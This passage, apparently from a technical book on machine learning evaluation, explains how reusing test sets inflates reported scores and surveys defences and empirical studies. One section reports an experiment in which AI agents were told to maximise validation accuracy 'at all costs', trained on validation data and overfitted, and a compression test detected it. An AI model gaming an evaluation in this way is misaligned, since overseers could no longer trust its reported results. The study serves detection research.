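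*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, by Dwork and colleagues, bases this protection on *differential privacy*, a method for publishing statistics about a database without exposing the people in it. The method adds enough noise that replacing any one record would hardly change the probability of any answer. If the answers reveal almost nothing about individual test examples, a developer can't use them to fit a model to their peculiarities.

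The test-set size needed for a given accuracy grows with the logarithm of the number of questions if the questions are fixed in advance. If each question can depend on earlier answers, the size grows in proportion to the number of questions when the answers are exact, but roughly with the square root of that number when noise is added. With noise, 100 times as many questions therefore need about ten times as many examples. Dwork and colleagues also found a method that needs far fewer examples, but it runs too slowly to be practical for data with many attributes.

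### Thresholdout

*Thresholdout*, from Dwork and colleagues' paper on holdout reuse, gives the developer full access to the training set but controls access to the test set. The developer can query Thresholdout for any average over examples, such as a model's accuracy.

1. Calculate the average on the training set and on the test set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, with some random noise added, report the training-set value.
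3. Otherwise, report the test-set value with noise added, and deduct one from a budget.
4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

When the two values agree, the developer learns only that they agree. More information leaks when they differ, and the budget limits how often that can happen. Until the budget runs out, every answer is likely to be within a chosen distance of the true value. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the test set, as long as the number that overfit the training set grows more slowly than the square of the test set's size.

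In the simulation with random attributes, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting. The accuracy it reported could be off by up to four points, because that was the threshold. When the researchers made 20 of the attributes informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

However, the theorem's guarantee requires a very large test set in realistic cases. Suppose a developer asks 100 questions, of which fewer than ten overfit, and wants every answer to be within five points with 95% confidence. Under the formulas in the proof, the developer needs about 55 million examples. Using a fresh test set for each question would take about 1,700 examples per question, or 170,000 in total. Dwork and colleagues don't intend the values in the proof for direct use, and they chose less demanding ones for their simulation. So the evidence that Thresholdout works on test sets of ordinary size comes from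 the simulation, not from the theorem.

Neural networks cause another problem because they often get nearly every training example right. If such a network gets 20% of test examples wrong, the training-set and test-set values always differ, so every question uses up some of the budget. Under the theorem, the evaluator can replace the training-set value with any other estimate, such as a score on a validation set, which would partly solve this problem.

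### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the *Ladder* for competitions, where the leaderboard only has to show the best score so far.

1. Choose a step size, such as one percentage point.
2. Score each new submission on the hidden labels.
3. If it beats the best published score by more than the step, publish its score, rounded to the nearest step.
4. Otherwise, publish the old best score again.

With steps of one point, the published score can improve only about 100 times, however many submissions there are. For k submissions and n test examples, the error in the best score is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). Like the bound for models fixed in advance, this bound grows very slowly with the number of submissions. But it shrinks more slowly as the test set grows, so halving it takes roughly eight times as many examples instead of four.

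The Ladder hides most of the scores that the majority-vote attack relies on. Among 1,000 random lists, only about seven will beat all the earlier ones, even if no minimum improvement is required, so the attacker has few lists to combine. When Blum and Hardt attacked a version of the Ladder, its published score was inflated only about as much as expected from picking the best random list.

That version sets its own step size by publishing a score only if the improvement is more than one standard error of the difference between the two models on the same examples. Blum and Hardt call this mainly a heuristic, since it runs many significance tests without correcting for their number. When they applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality, the ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's, so honest competitors there would have lost little.

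In general, though, a team whose real improvement is smaller than the step gets no credit and can't tell the improvement from a failure. Competitors can also weaken the protection by opening several accounts if each account has its own Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives a guarantee for this case, but the number of test examples it requires grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

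### The Generic Holdout

The method in *The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) releases no scores at all. It works for claims about patterns as well as models.

1. Split the data into an exploration set and a confirmation set, and form a claim from the exploration set.
2. Choose a test for the claim and the p-value it must reach.
3. Have a program run the test on the confirmation set and answer only "pass" or "fail".
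4. Revise the claim or form a new one, and repeat until a set number of claims have passed.

If the developer makes up to s tests and stops after c passes, the chance of accepting any false claim is at most s^c × p, where p is the false-alarm rate of each test. When c is 1, this is the Bonferroni correction. A developer who wants to make 100 attempts and keep the overall risk to 5% needs a p-value of 0.0005. Allowing a second pass lowers the required p-value to 0.000005.

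The Bonferroni correction is enough for the first claim that passes because every earlier result was "fail". The developer could, in principle, have listed all the claims beforehand by asking what they would try next after each failure, so the claims can be treated as fixed in advance even though the developer thought of them one at a time. After a pass, the developer may test different claims than they would have after a failure, so the correction then has to allow for a pass at any point in the list.

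An analyst who suspects that a model is weak on snow could use this method to test one suspicion after another on the same confirmation set. The analyst would learn only whether each claim passed or failed, not how narrowly it failed or how large the weakness is. Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest keeping another small set to measure the claims that pass. Because their method limits the number of passes, it suits searches in which few claims are true, and an auditor of a poor model would soon reach the limit. False claims would be more of a problem for Thresholdout, because it uses up its budget on patterns that exist only in the training set.

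These approaches have very different guarantees. The table gives the largest error each guarantee allows, with 95% confidence, for 1,000 models and 10,000 test examples.

| What the evaluator releases | Largest error allowed by the guarantee |
|---|---|
| Every score, with all models fixed in advance | 2.3 points |
| Every score, with models that may depend on earlier scores | 68 points |
| Ladder scores, with a step of 5 points | 16 points |
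| Pass or fail on a required score, stopping at the first pass | 2.2 points |

### Why few benchmarks use these methods

The guarantees for Thresholdout and the Ladder are too weak to be reassuring for a test set of ordinary size. The Generic Holdout has a much better guarantee, but it doesn't reveal what developers most want to know, such as how close they came and which examples the model got wrong. All three methods also require secret labels, so they can't be used on a benchmark that has already published its labels. Competition organisers can more simply rank the final entries on labels that nobody has used before.

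The worst case is also uncommon, judging by most of the evidence from ordinary practice. Blum and Hardt suggest one reason. A developer who uses the test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best is in effect following the Ladder, because they don't act on small differences even though they see the exact score.

### Leaderboards with many notions of "best"

This explanation assumes that everybody agrees on which model is best. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, examine what happens when a benchmark reports several scores and users weight them differently. Suppose three models have these error rates on two tasks:

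| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 90% |
| B | 40% | 40% |
| C | 90% | 10% |

If a developer submits models A, B and C in that order, each sets a record for some users. B beats A for users who weight the tasks equally, and C beats both for users who care only about task 2. With one overall score, C would not have set a record. With more tasks, many more models can set a record under some weighting, and developers learn something about the test set from every record.

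Allouah and Duchi prove that, in the worst case, the test-set size needed for k submissions grows as log k if the number of criteria and the accuracy are fixed. This is the same rate as for models fixed in advance. But the required size grows exponentially with the number of criteria, and once there are about log k criteria, it reaches order √k, the full size required to answer adaptive questions. For a million submissions, log k is about 14 and √k is 1,000. The formulas leave out constants, so these figures show growth rates, not actual test-set sizes.

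The √k requirement remains even if the leaderboard hides the scores and names only the approximate winner for each weighting, because a developer can work out a hidden score by entering models that just beat it or just miss it. Restricting the weightings helps more. If users can compare models on only one criterion at a time, the √k requirement applies only once there are about k criteria, rather than log k. However, users who care about a combination of tasks then can't compare models on it.

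The researchers also attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks that each had five to ten criteria. They split each benchmark's questions into a reused part and a held-out part, and chose two models with different strengths. Each submission was a "router", a random rule that assigns each question to one of the two models. Because they already had both models' results on every question, they could score thousands of routers without running either model.

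They compared two kinds of feedback. With a *single score*, the attacker saw a router's overall score only if it set a new record. With *Pareto feedback*, the attacker saw a router's score on every task unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on all tasks and better on at least one. The attacker kept promising routers and combined them by majority vote, as in the attack with random answers. The final router was a *false winner* if it ranked first against the original models on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones.

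| Benchmark | False winners, Pareto feedback | False winners, single score |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 93% | 56% |
| LiveBench | 88% | 76% |
| HELM Lite | 99% | 1% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 100% | 61% |
| Average | 95% | 49% |

The attacks used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the others, with 250 trials per benchmark. The final router did not rank first on the held-out questions in any trial.

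A single score had a lower false-winner rate than Pareto feedback on all four benchmarks, but the rate was still high, averaging 49%. One reason is that the leaderboard revealed every new record, however small. On HELM Capabilities, ignoring improvements of half a point or less cut the false-winner rate to 8% with a single score and 67% with Pareto feedback. Larger margins reduced the rate further but could also hide real improvements.

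These were deliberate attacks, and honest developers don't submit thousands of random routers. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary work has the same effect, but their results weaken the argument that developers are safe if they react only to clear improvements. A team that checks every new version on snow, night and beach photos has several measures of "best", and can keep finding a version that improves on one of them.

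### Rules for using a test set

A team can decide before it starts how many models it will score on the test set. By the Hoeffding and union bounds, about 8,400 test examples are enough to score all of 20 finished models to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence. The team should train all 20 before it sees any of the scores.

If the team wants to use test results to guide later models, it can train in batches and use a separate test set for each batch. With 100 models in five batches of 20, it needs about 10,400 examples per set, or 52,000 in all, for the same guarantee across all 100 models. If it trained them one at a time and let each score influence the next model, it would need 100 sets of that size. Most teams can't collect even five, so they should make everyday choices on a validation set and keep the test set for a few milestones.

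Keeping the labels hidden prevents developers from training on them or reading the model's errors, but developers can still overfit to the test set through its scores, as the attack with random answers did without seeing any labels. Whoever holds the labels should therefore also limit submissions, avoid reporting scores to more decimal places than needed, and record every query, including queries about slices.

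A test set that has guided a round of development can become a validation set. 1cademy, a learning site with notes on *Dive into Deep Learning*, recommends keeping several test sets for a long project and converting each one in this way after use. The team can then freely inspect the model's errors on that set.

Waiting for clear evidence of overfitting before retiring a test set is risky, because overfitting can be hard to detect. Suppose the best of 100 models scores three points too high on 1,000 test examples. If the team checked it on 1,000 fresh examples, an ordinary two-proportion test would detect the drop only about 40% of the time. Retiring test sets on a schedule avoids relying on this check.

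The simplest way to get a valid interval for a selected model is to score it once on fresh examples. If there are none, the team can widen the interval to allow for every model compared, provided it fixed those models in advance. For the best of 100 models, a Bonferroni correction extends the interval about 3.5 standard errors on either side of the score, instead of 1.96. If the winning model scores 83.1% on 1,000 examples and its true accuracy is 80%, the corrected interval of 79.0% to 87.2% includes the true value, while the ordinary interval of 80.8% to 85.4% misses it.

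Old test results can help a team check whether an update improves the model it selected. Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, point out that the selected model's score is probably inflated, which makes it harder for the update to look like an improvement. The old results also save work, because the team only has to run the updated model. With 256 new evaluations, it can compare the two models on 256 old examples, but on only 128 fresh ones, where it would have to run both.

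Chen and Li prove that a one-sided version of McNemar's test still has at most a 5% chance of approving an update that is no improvement, however strongly the original candidates' errors are correlated. The proof assumes that examples are independent and scored right or wrong, and that the team fixes the method of updating before seeing the candidates' results. The guarantee no longer applies if a developer designs the update after reading the selected model's errors. In two experiments that deliberately mixed good and bad updates, using the test gave accuracy 1.9 and 16.8 percentage points higher than accepting every update. The experiments did not show that it led to more accurate models than a well-calibrated test on fresh examples with the same number of evaluations.

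## How much reuse has inflated results in practice

When each model can depend on earlier scores, the theoretical limit on the error is 68 percentage points for 1,000 models and 10,000 test examples. Measured inflation on test sets of that size has mostly been about one point or less. Inflation is hard to measure because distribution shift can also lower a model's accuracy on new examples.

### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

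By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets for almost ten years. CIFAR-10 has tiny images in ten classes, and ImageNet has larger photos in 1,000 classes. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for both by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. They took new images from the same sources and had people check the labels under the original instructions. The new test sets had 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

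Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

| Model | Original test set | New test set | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, an older method (random features) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

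With 10,000 images, chance explains a drop of only about one point. The rest had to come from overfitting or from a shift between the old and new images. To tell these apart, Recht and colleagues compared older models with newer ones. The newer models dropped less, although overfitting should have made them drop more, since researchers had spent more years tuning them on the same test images. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet, and the models ranked in almost the same order on both sets.

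The researchers also found a shift large enough to explain the drop. They had asked at least ten workers whether each ImageNet photo showed its labelled object. Accuracy fell by 11.8 points on average when they chose new photos with about the same level of agreement as the originals, but rose by 2.1 points when they chose the photos with the highest agreement. Both sets came from the same website and had correct labels, so a detail of how people select photos can change accuracy by about 14 points.

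This is good evidence against severe overfitting, but a small amount could have gone unnoticed. A harder test set can produce a slope above 1 on its own. For example, if the new images had doubled every model's error rate, each point of accuracy gained on the old set would have meant a gain of two points on the new one. Slight inflation that grew over the years could have lowered the slope without bringing it below 1. Recht and colleagues also acknowledge that they would have missed any inflation that was about the same for every model. Detecting it would take new test data with no distribution shift.

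### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle normally divides each competition's test examples at random between the public leaderboard and the private final ranking. A random split creates no distribution shift, so a gap between a submission's public and private scores must come from chance or overfitting. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared these scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019).

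Roelofs and colleagues looked most closely at the 34 contests scored by accuracy. In most of these, the public and private scores were nearly equal, even after as many as 35,000 submissions. The average gap was usually under two points and favoured the private part about as often as the public part. Five contests had larger gaps. One had a split that wasn't random, and the other four had very little test data. One of those four had a public part of 90 examples, and another had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. The researchers suggest at least 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum.

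The top submissions showed more signs of overfitting than the rest. In a contest to predict insurance purchases, the top 10% of submissions scored about one point higher on the public part than on the private part. Across the four largest contests, gaps too big to be likely by chance were most common among the top submissions and least common among teams' first attempts, made before they had any feedback. So some overfitting probably occurred, but it was small.

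Individual teams sometimes did worse. The 2020 paper *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* describes a contest in which nearly 2,000 participants tried to find signs of the Higgs boson in physics data. It reports that one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, led the public leaderboard, and finished eighth. The team's public score had a sharp peak that was missing from its private score.

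A fall in rank is weaker evidence than a fall in score, because tiny random differences can reorder entries that are nearly tied. On the leaderboard of *MS MARCO* (2021), a benchmark for search engines, the top entry on 5,793 public queries ranked third or fourth on average on 45 private ones. With so few private queries, this could easily be noise. Chance can also make public scores lower than private ones. In the photo-quality contest that Blum and Hardt studied, the 50 leading submissions did slightly worse on the public part than on the private part, apparently because the public part happened to contain more hard examples.

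*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a newer review of the platform, plots public and private scores over time for some recent contests and for those with the largest average gaps between the two scores. The second group shows that large gaps still occur, but not how common they are, because its contests were chosen for their large gaps.

Kaggle results may also understate how much test-set reuse inflates scores in research. Kaggle competitors know the private score decides who wins, so they have reason to distrust small gains on the public leaderboard. Researchers who publish scores on an open benchmark are usually not scored on a second, hidden test set.

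### Tuning 36,000 models on test data

*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) measures the effect of choosing a model's settings on the test data. According to the paper, widely used software already does this. Organisers often keep the official test labels secret, so developers tune their models on the public validation set and report scores on the same set.

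The researchers tested eight model designs on each of five benchmarks, making 40 pairs. For each pair, they repeated the following procedure 30 times:

1. Split the data at random into training, validation and test sets.
2. Train the design 30 times, with random choices of settings such as the learning rate.
3. Pick the model that scores best on the validation set, and the one that scores best on the test set.
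4. Compare the test scores of the two picks.

Both picks came from the same 30 models, and all the data came from one pool, so any advantage of the second pick was due to choosing on the test set. The table lists the results by benchmark, in order of size. A design "overtook" another if test-tuning moved its average score from below the other's to above it.

| Benchmark | Examples in the pool | Average inflation (points) | Designs that overtook another when test-tuned alone | Designs that overtook another when all were test-tuned |
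|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (text) | 2,767 | 1.8 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| MNIST-1D (simplified digits) | 4,000 | 1.1 | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| MRPC (text) | 4,076 | 1.3 | 5 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| CoLA (text) | 9,594 | 0.6 | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 60,000 | 0.1 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

In 35 of the 40 pairs, the inflation was smaller than the standard deviation of the design's score between runs. But inflation does more harm than noise of the same size, because it always favours the test-tuned model, whereas noise can go either way and averages out over many runs. This is why, for 18 of the 40 designs, tuning only that design on the test set moved it ahead of another.

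When every design was tuned on the test set, the inflation mostly cancelled out. Only two designs overtook another, and each had trailed by at most 0.3 points. The best design was the same on every benchmark. CIFAR-10 contributes little to this finding, because its designs were too far apart in accuracy for tuning to reorder them.

These rankings use averages over 30 runs, and rankings from a single run are less stable. Tuning all eight designs on the test set reversed the order of 1.0 to 3.6 of their 28 pairs per run, depending on the benchmark. Two runs that were both tuned on validation data ordered even more pairs differently, from 2.5 to 7.2.

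The main limitation is that the settings were random, so no choice depended on an earlier score. The experiment therefore measured the effect of picking the best of 30 models, not the effect of adaptive reuse. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that methods that learn from earlier results, including tuning by hand, could overfit more.

### Similar models, many classes and forgetful analysts

Deliberate attacks can badly overfit a test set, so something about ordinary model development must usually prevent this. Blum and Hardt suggested that developers react only to clear improvements. Other researchers have proposed explanations compatible with this one.

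Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, argue that developers mostly test similar models. They compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were, on average, both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. Their errors therefore had a correlation of about 0.6, which would make the inflation from picking the best of many equally good models more than a third smaller.

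Similarity between models also improves the guarantee for models fixed in advance. With ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, a careful version of the union bound allows about 257,000 models if every score must be within one percentage point of its true value with 95% confidence. Taking similarity into account allows about four times as many. Mania and colleagues get 100 million by assuming that some images are easy for every model and that the models err independently on the rest. They admit that real ImageNet models don't quite fit this assumption.

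Having many classes may also limit inflation. With two classes, a random list of answers gets about half of them right, and a slightly better score gives useful information about the hidden labels. With 1,000 classes, a random guess is right once in 1,000 times, so a score gives very little information about most labels. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, prove that in the worst case, the number of submissions needed for a given inflation grows at least in proportion to the number of classes. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) later worked out how much overfitting is possible for any number of classes.

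This protection is weaker against someone who already has a good model. Feldman and colleagues attacked ImageNet by starting from a standard classifier and choosing only among its few most likely answers for each image, rather than all 1,000 classes. Their best attack still gained only about three points from 5,000 submissions, whereas the majority-vote attack on yes-or-no questions gained seven with the same ratio of submissions to examples.

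Zrnic and Hardt (2019), in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, consider how much an analyst remembers. The majority-vote attack works only if the first score counts as much as the last, but people tend to give more weight to recent results. Suppose the influence of an old score is multiplied by λ each round, where λ is less than 1. For t questions on n examples, the error can then be kept to the order of √(K log t / n), where

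K = ln(1/(1 − λ)) / ln(1/λ)

For a fixed λ, this bound grows as slowly with the number of questions as the bound for questions fixed in advance. But K, which multiplies the number of examples needed, depends heavily on λ. K is 1 if the influence halves each round, 22 if it falls by 10% and 458 if it falls by 1%. Zrnic and Hardt prove a similar result for analysts who stick to their first impressions and pay less and less attention to new scores.

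Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, are not convinced by these explanations. They consider the claim about researchers' memories untestable and say it gives no way to detect overfitting. They find Mania and colleagues' stronger assumption hard to verify. They also doubt that the result about classes applies to real datasets, because its proof uses an unnatural dataset.

### Models that take few words to describe

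Arora and Zhang's own explanation is that successful models are easy to describe. If a description has k bits, there are at most 2^k possible descriptions, and therefore at most 2^k models that somebody could build from one. If that person knows nothing about the test set, the list of possible models was in effect fixed before anyone collected it. The union bound then applies however many models the researchers tried and however they used the scores. For N test examples, the error is at most

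√((k ln 2 + ln 40) / 2N)

with 95% confidence.

The length of the description depends on what the reader already knows. Arora and Zhang imagine a referee who knew everything about the field when the test set was created but has been asleep since. This referee would understand "train with momentum 0.9", because momentum is older than ImageNet. "Use batch normalization" would need a full explanation, because researchers invented it later and may have adopted it partly because it raised ImageNet scores.

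Arora and Zhang wrote such a description for ResNet-152, a well-known ImageNet model, and estimated its length at 426 bits. With 50,000 images, the formula above limits the gap between the measured and true error rates to 5.5 percentage points. A sharper version, which uses the fact that low error rates vary less by chance, reduces this to 2.9 points. The model's measured error rate was 4.49% (counting an answer as wrong only if the right label wasn't among its five best guesses), so its true error rate should be at most 7.39%. This rules out a much larger gap, but the true error rate could still be up to 65% higher than the measured one.

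The 426-bit figure also depends on some generous choices. Arora and Zhang count English text at one bit per character, and they assume the referee already knows about AlexNet, which its developers may have designed without using this test set. If the referee doesn't know about AlexNet, the description takes 729 bits and the limit rises to 8.49%.

### AI research agents as referees

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, replaced the imaginary referee with an AI agent, which can start work with no memory of earlier experiments. They used Claude Opus in three roles on eight datasets, including images, text and census records:

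1. An *explorer* trained one model after another, for up to several hundred rounds, and saw each model's validation score but not the validation examples.
2. Whenever the explorer reached a new best score (a *checkpoint*), a *compressor* summarised its method in at most 32 or 64 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
3. A *reproducer* received only this summary, the training data and some starter code, and tried to build an equally good model.

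With 32-token summaries, reproducers matched the explorer's validation score to within 5% at 38 of 41 checkpoints. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. With an empty summary, reproducers matched only the explorer's first attempt, so the summaries contained useful information.

The explorers' scores on a third, untouched set of examples stayed close to their validation scores on all eight datasets. This partly answers the main objection to Fregonara and colleagues' experiment, because these agents did use earlier scores to decide what to try next. Most of the validation sets were large, though. Seven had between 5,000 and 50,000 examples, and the other had five million tokens of text.

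In another experiment, the explorer saw only whether each model had beaten the previous best. It did at least as well on the untouched examples as an explorer that saw exact scores.

One-bit answers also give a much tighter guarantee than exact scores. Suppose the agent makes at most 50 submissions and stops after seven improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so the other six can fall among the remaining 49 in about 14 million ways. With 5,000 validation examples, a union bound over these possibilities limits the error at the seventh improvement to 4.7 points. With exact scores for all 50 models, the limit would be about 21 points.

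The formal guarantee for 32-token summaries is weak. With 100,000 possible tokens and 5,000 examples, it limits overfitting only to about 20 points. Bertran and colleagues consider this too pessimistic because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely, although the summaries use a narrow technical shorthand. The evidence that the explorers didn't overfit therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

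To test whether the method would detect overfitting, the researchers then encouraged the explorers to overfit. They told them to maximise validation accuracy "at all costs" and gave them the validation examples. For some tasks they also used smaller validation sets or added wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data. At all 38, reproducers with 128-token summaries failed to match the explorer. They also failed at 6 of the other 64, and these 6 failures were false alarms.

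This shows that the method catches blatant cheating. Many of these explorers had trained on the validation examples, which is closer to contamination than to adaptive reuse. The thresholds are also too coarse to flag the inflation of one or two points that Fregonara and colleagues found on small datasets. For a model with 80% accuracy, a 5% relative difference is four points.

Claude, the reproducer, also starts with more information than Arora and Zhang's referee, because its training data includes years of published research on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. If it had memorised parts of the validation data, a short summary could let it recover more information than the summary appears to contain. Bertran and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment on data newer than the model.

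### Memorised questions in language-model tests

Language models may also have been trained on the test questions. Zhang, Da and colleagues investigated this for GSM8k, a popular set of school maths problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the same style, and kept it private.

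Several checks suggest that the new GSM1k problems are no harder than the old GSM8k ones. People asked to pick out the GSM1k problem from a group of five succeeded 22% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones. Two language models trained only on data from before 2021, the year GSM8k appeared, did about equally well on both sets. Distribution shift is therefore an unlikely explanation for a large drop in accuracy on GSM1k.

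The models with the largest drops scored about eight points lower on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families also scored lower at almost every size, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. The most overfitted models could still do arithmetic. Phi-2 dropped by six points but solved more than half of the new problems.

Contamination and adaptive reuse would both produce a drop on new questions, but only contamination would make a model better at reciting the old ones. Models with larger drops also tended to assign a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8k problems. The relationship was moderate (a squared rank correlation of 0.36), so memorisation probably explains part of the drop but not necessarily all of it. Some little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard also did much worse on GSM1k, which could be due to contamination, choosing models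 by their GSM8k scores, or both.

### Choosing the best of 27 private models

Chatbot Arena has no fixed questions; visitors enter their own prompts, see answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better one. This makes memorising old questions less useful, but developers can still pick the best of many scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4.

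If the 27 versions had been equally good, the highest-rated one would have scored, on average, about two standard errors above its true rating. Similarity between models limits this kind of inflation on ImageNet, because similar classifiers get many of the same photos wrong. It doesn't help much on Arena, where each model receives its own prompts and votes, so the chance errors in the ratings are largely independent. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every result and limiting each company to a small number of private versions, such as three at a time.

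The researchers also found that companies could gain by training on Arena data. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 30%. When they increased the share of Arena data in one model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

With this gain, the model may really have become better at answering the kinds of prompts that Arena visitors write, and new visitors might well agree, so it is not test-set overfitting or contamination in the usual sense. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the model had improved equally at everything else. Several of the researchers disclose that they had submitted models to the leaderboard for the company Cohere, so they had an interest in its rules.

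I expect a similar comparison of public and private questions would best measure adaptive reuse in language-model benchmarks. Allouah and Duchi made one for four benchmarks, but only under deliberate attack, so their figures show what is possible rather than what ordinary developers do. Averaged across the benchmarks, the gap exceeded 4.1 points in one trial in ten when the attacker saw a single score, and 8.4 points when it saw a score for every task.

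### Why slices are less reliable than overall scores

All of these studies compare overall scores, which can be accurate even when many of the patterns found in slices of the test set are false, because chance errors in different slices cancel out. In the earlier example of 1,000 photos in 50 groups, where the model has no real weakness, one group might have eight errors and another none. On new photos, both would have about four, but the overall score would still be about 80%. A study like Roelofs and colleagues' would find no overfitting, even though an analyst could have reported two false patterns.

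Slices are also much smaller than whole test sets, so a claim about one can be far off even when it was chosen from few options. Choosing one of 50 groups takes fewer than six bits to describe, which by Arora and Zhang's reasoning should leave little room for overfitting. With 95% confidence, a choice among 50 possibilities limits the error to about 6 points if the claim is measured on all 1,000 photos, but only to 44 points if it is measured on 20. On Kaggle, the large gaps appeared in contests with about 100 test examples or a handful of people, and many slices are smaller than that. If snow appears in 2% of photos, a test set would need 500,000 photos to include 10,000 with snow, Roelofs and colleagues' minimum.

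The other explanations for mild overfitting don't apply to someone who reads a model's errors. Kaggle's competitors and Bertran and colleagues' ordinary explorers saw only scores, while a reader of errors sees individual examples and can word a pattern to fit them. Having 1,000 classes doesn't help either, because a claim about errors depends only on whether each answer is right or wrong. In Johnson and colleagues' study, 65% of the patterns that participants described from random errors were wrong, even though the model had never trained on those photos.

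The similarity between models can even make a false pattern more convincing. Suppose a model gets 8 of 20 snow photos wrong by chance, and the team tests a second model on the same photos. If both models have a true error rate of 20% and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, as on ImageNet, the second model will get about 6.4 of the 20 wrong on average, instead of 4. The team may take this as independent confirmation that models struggle with snow, even though both results come from the same 20 photos.
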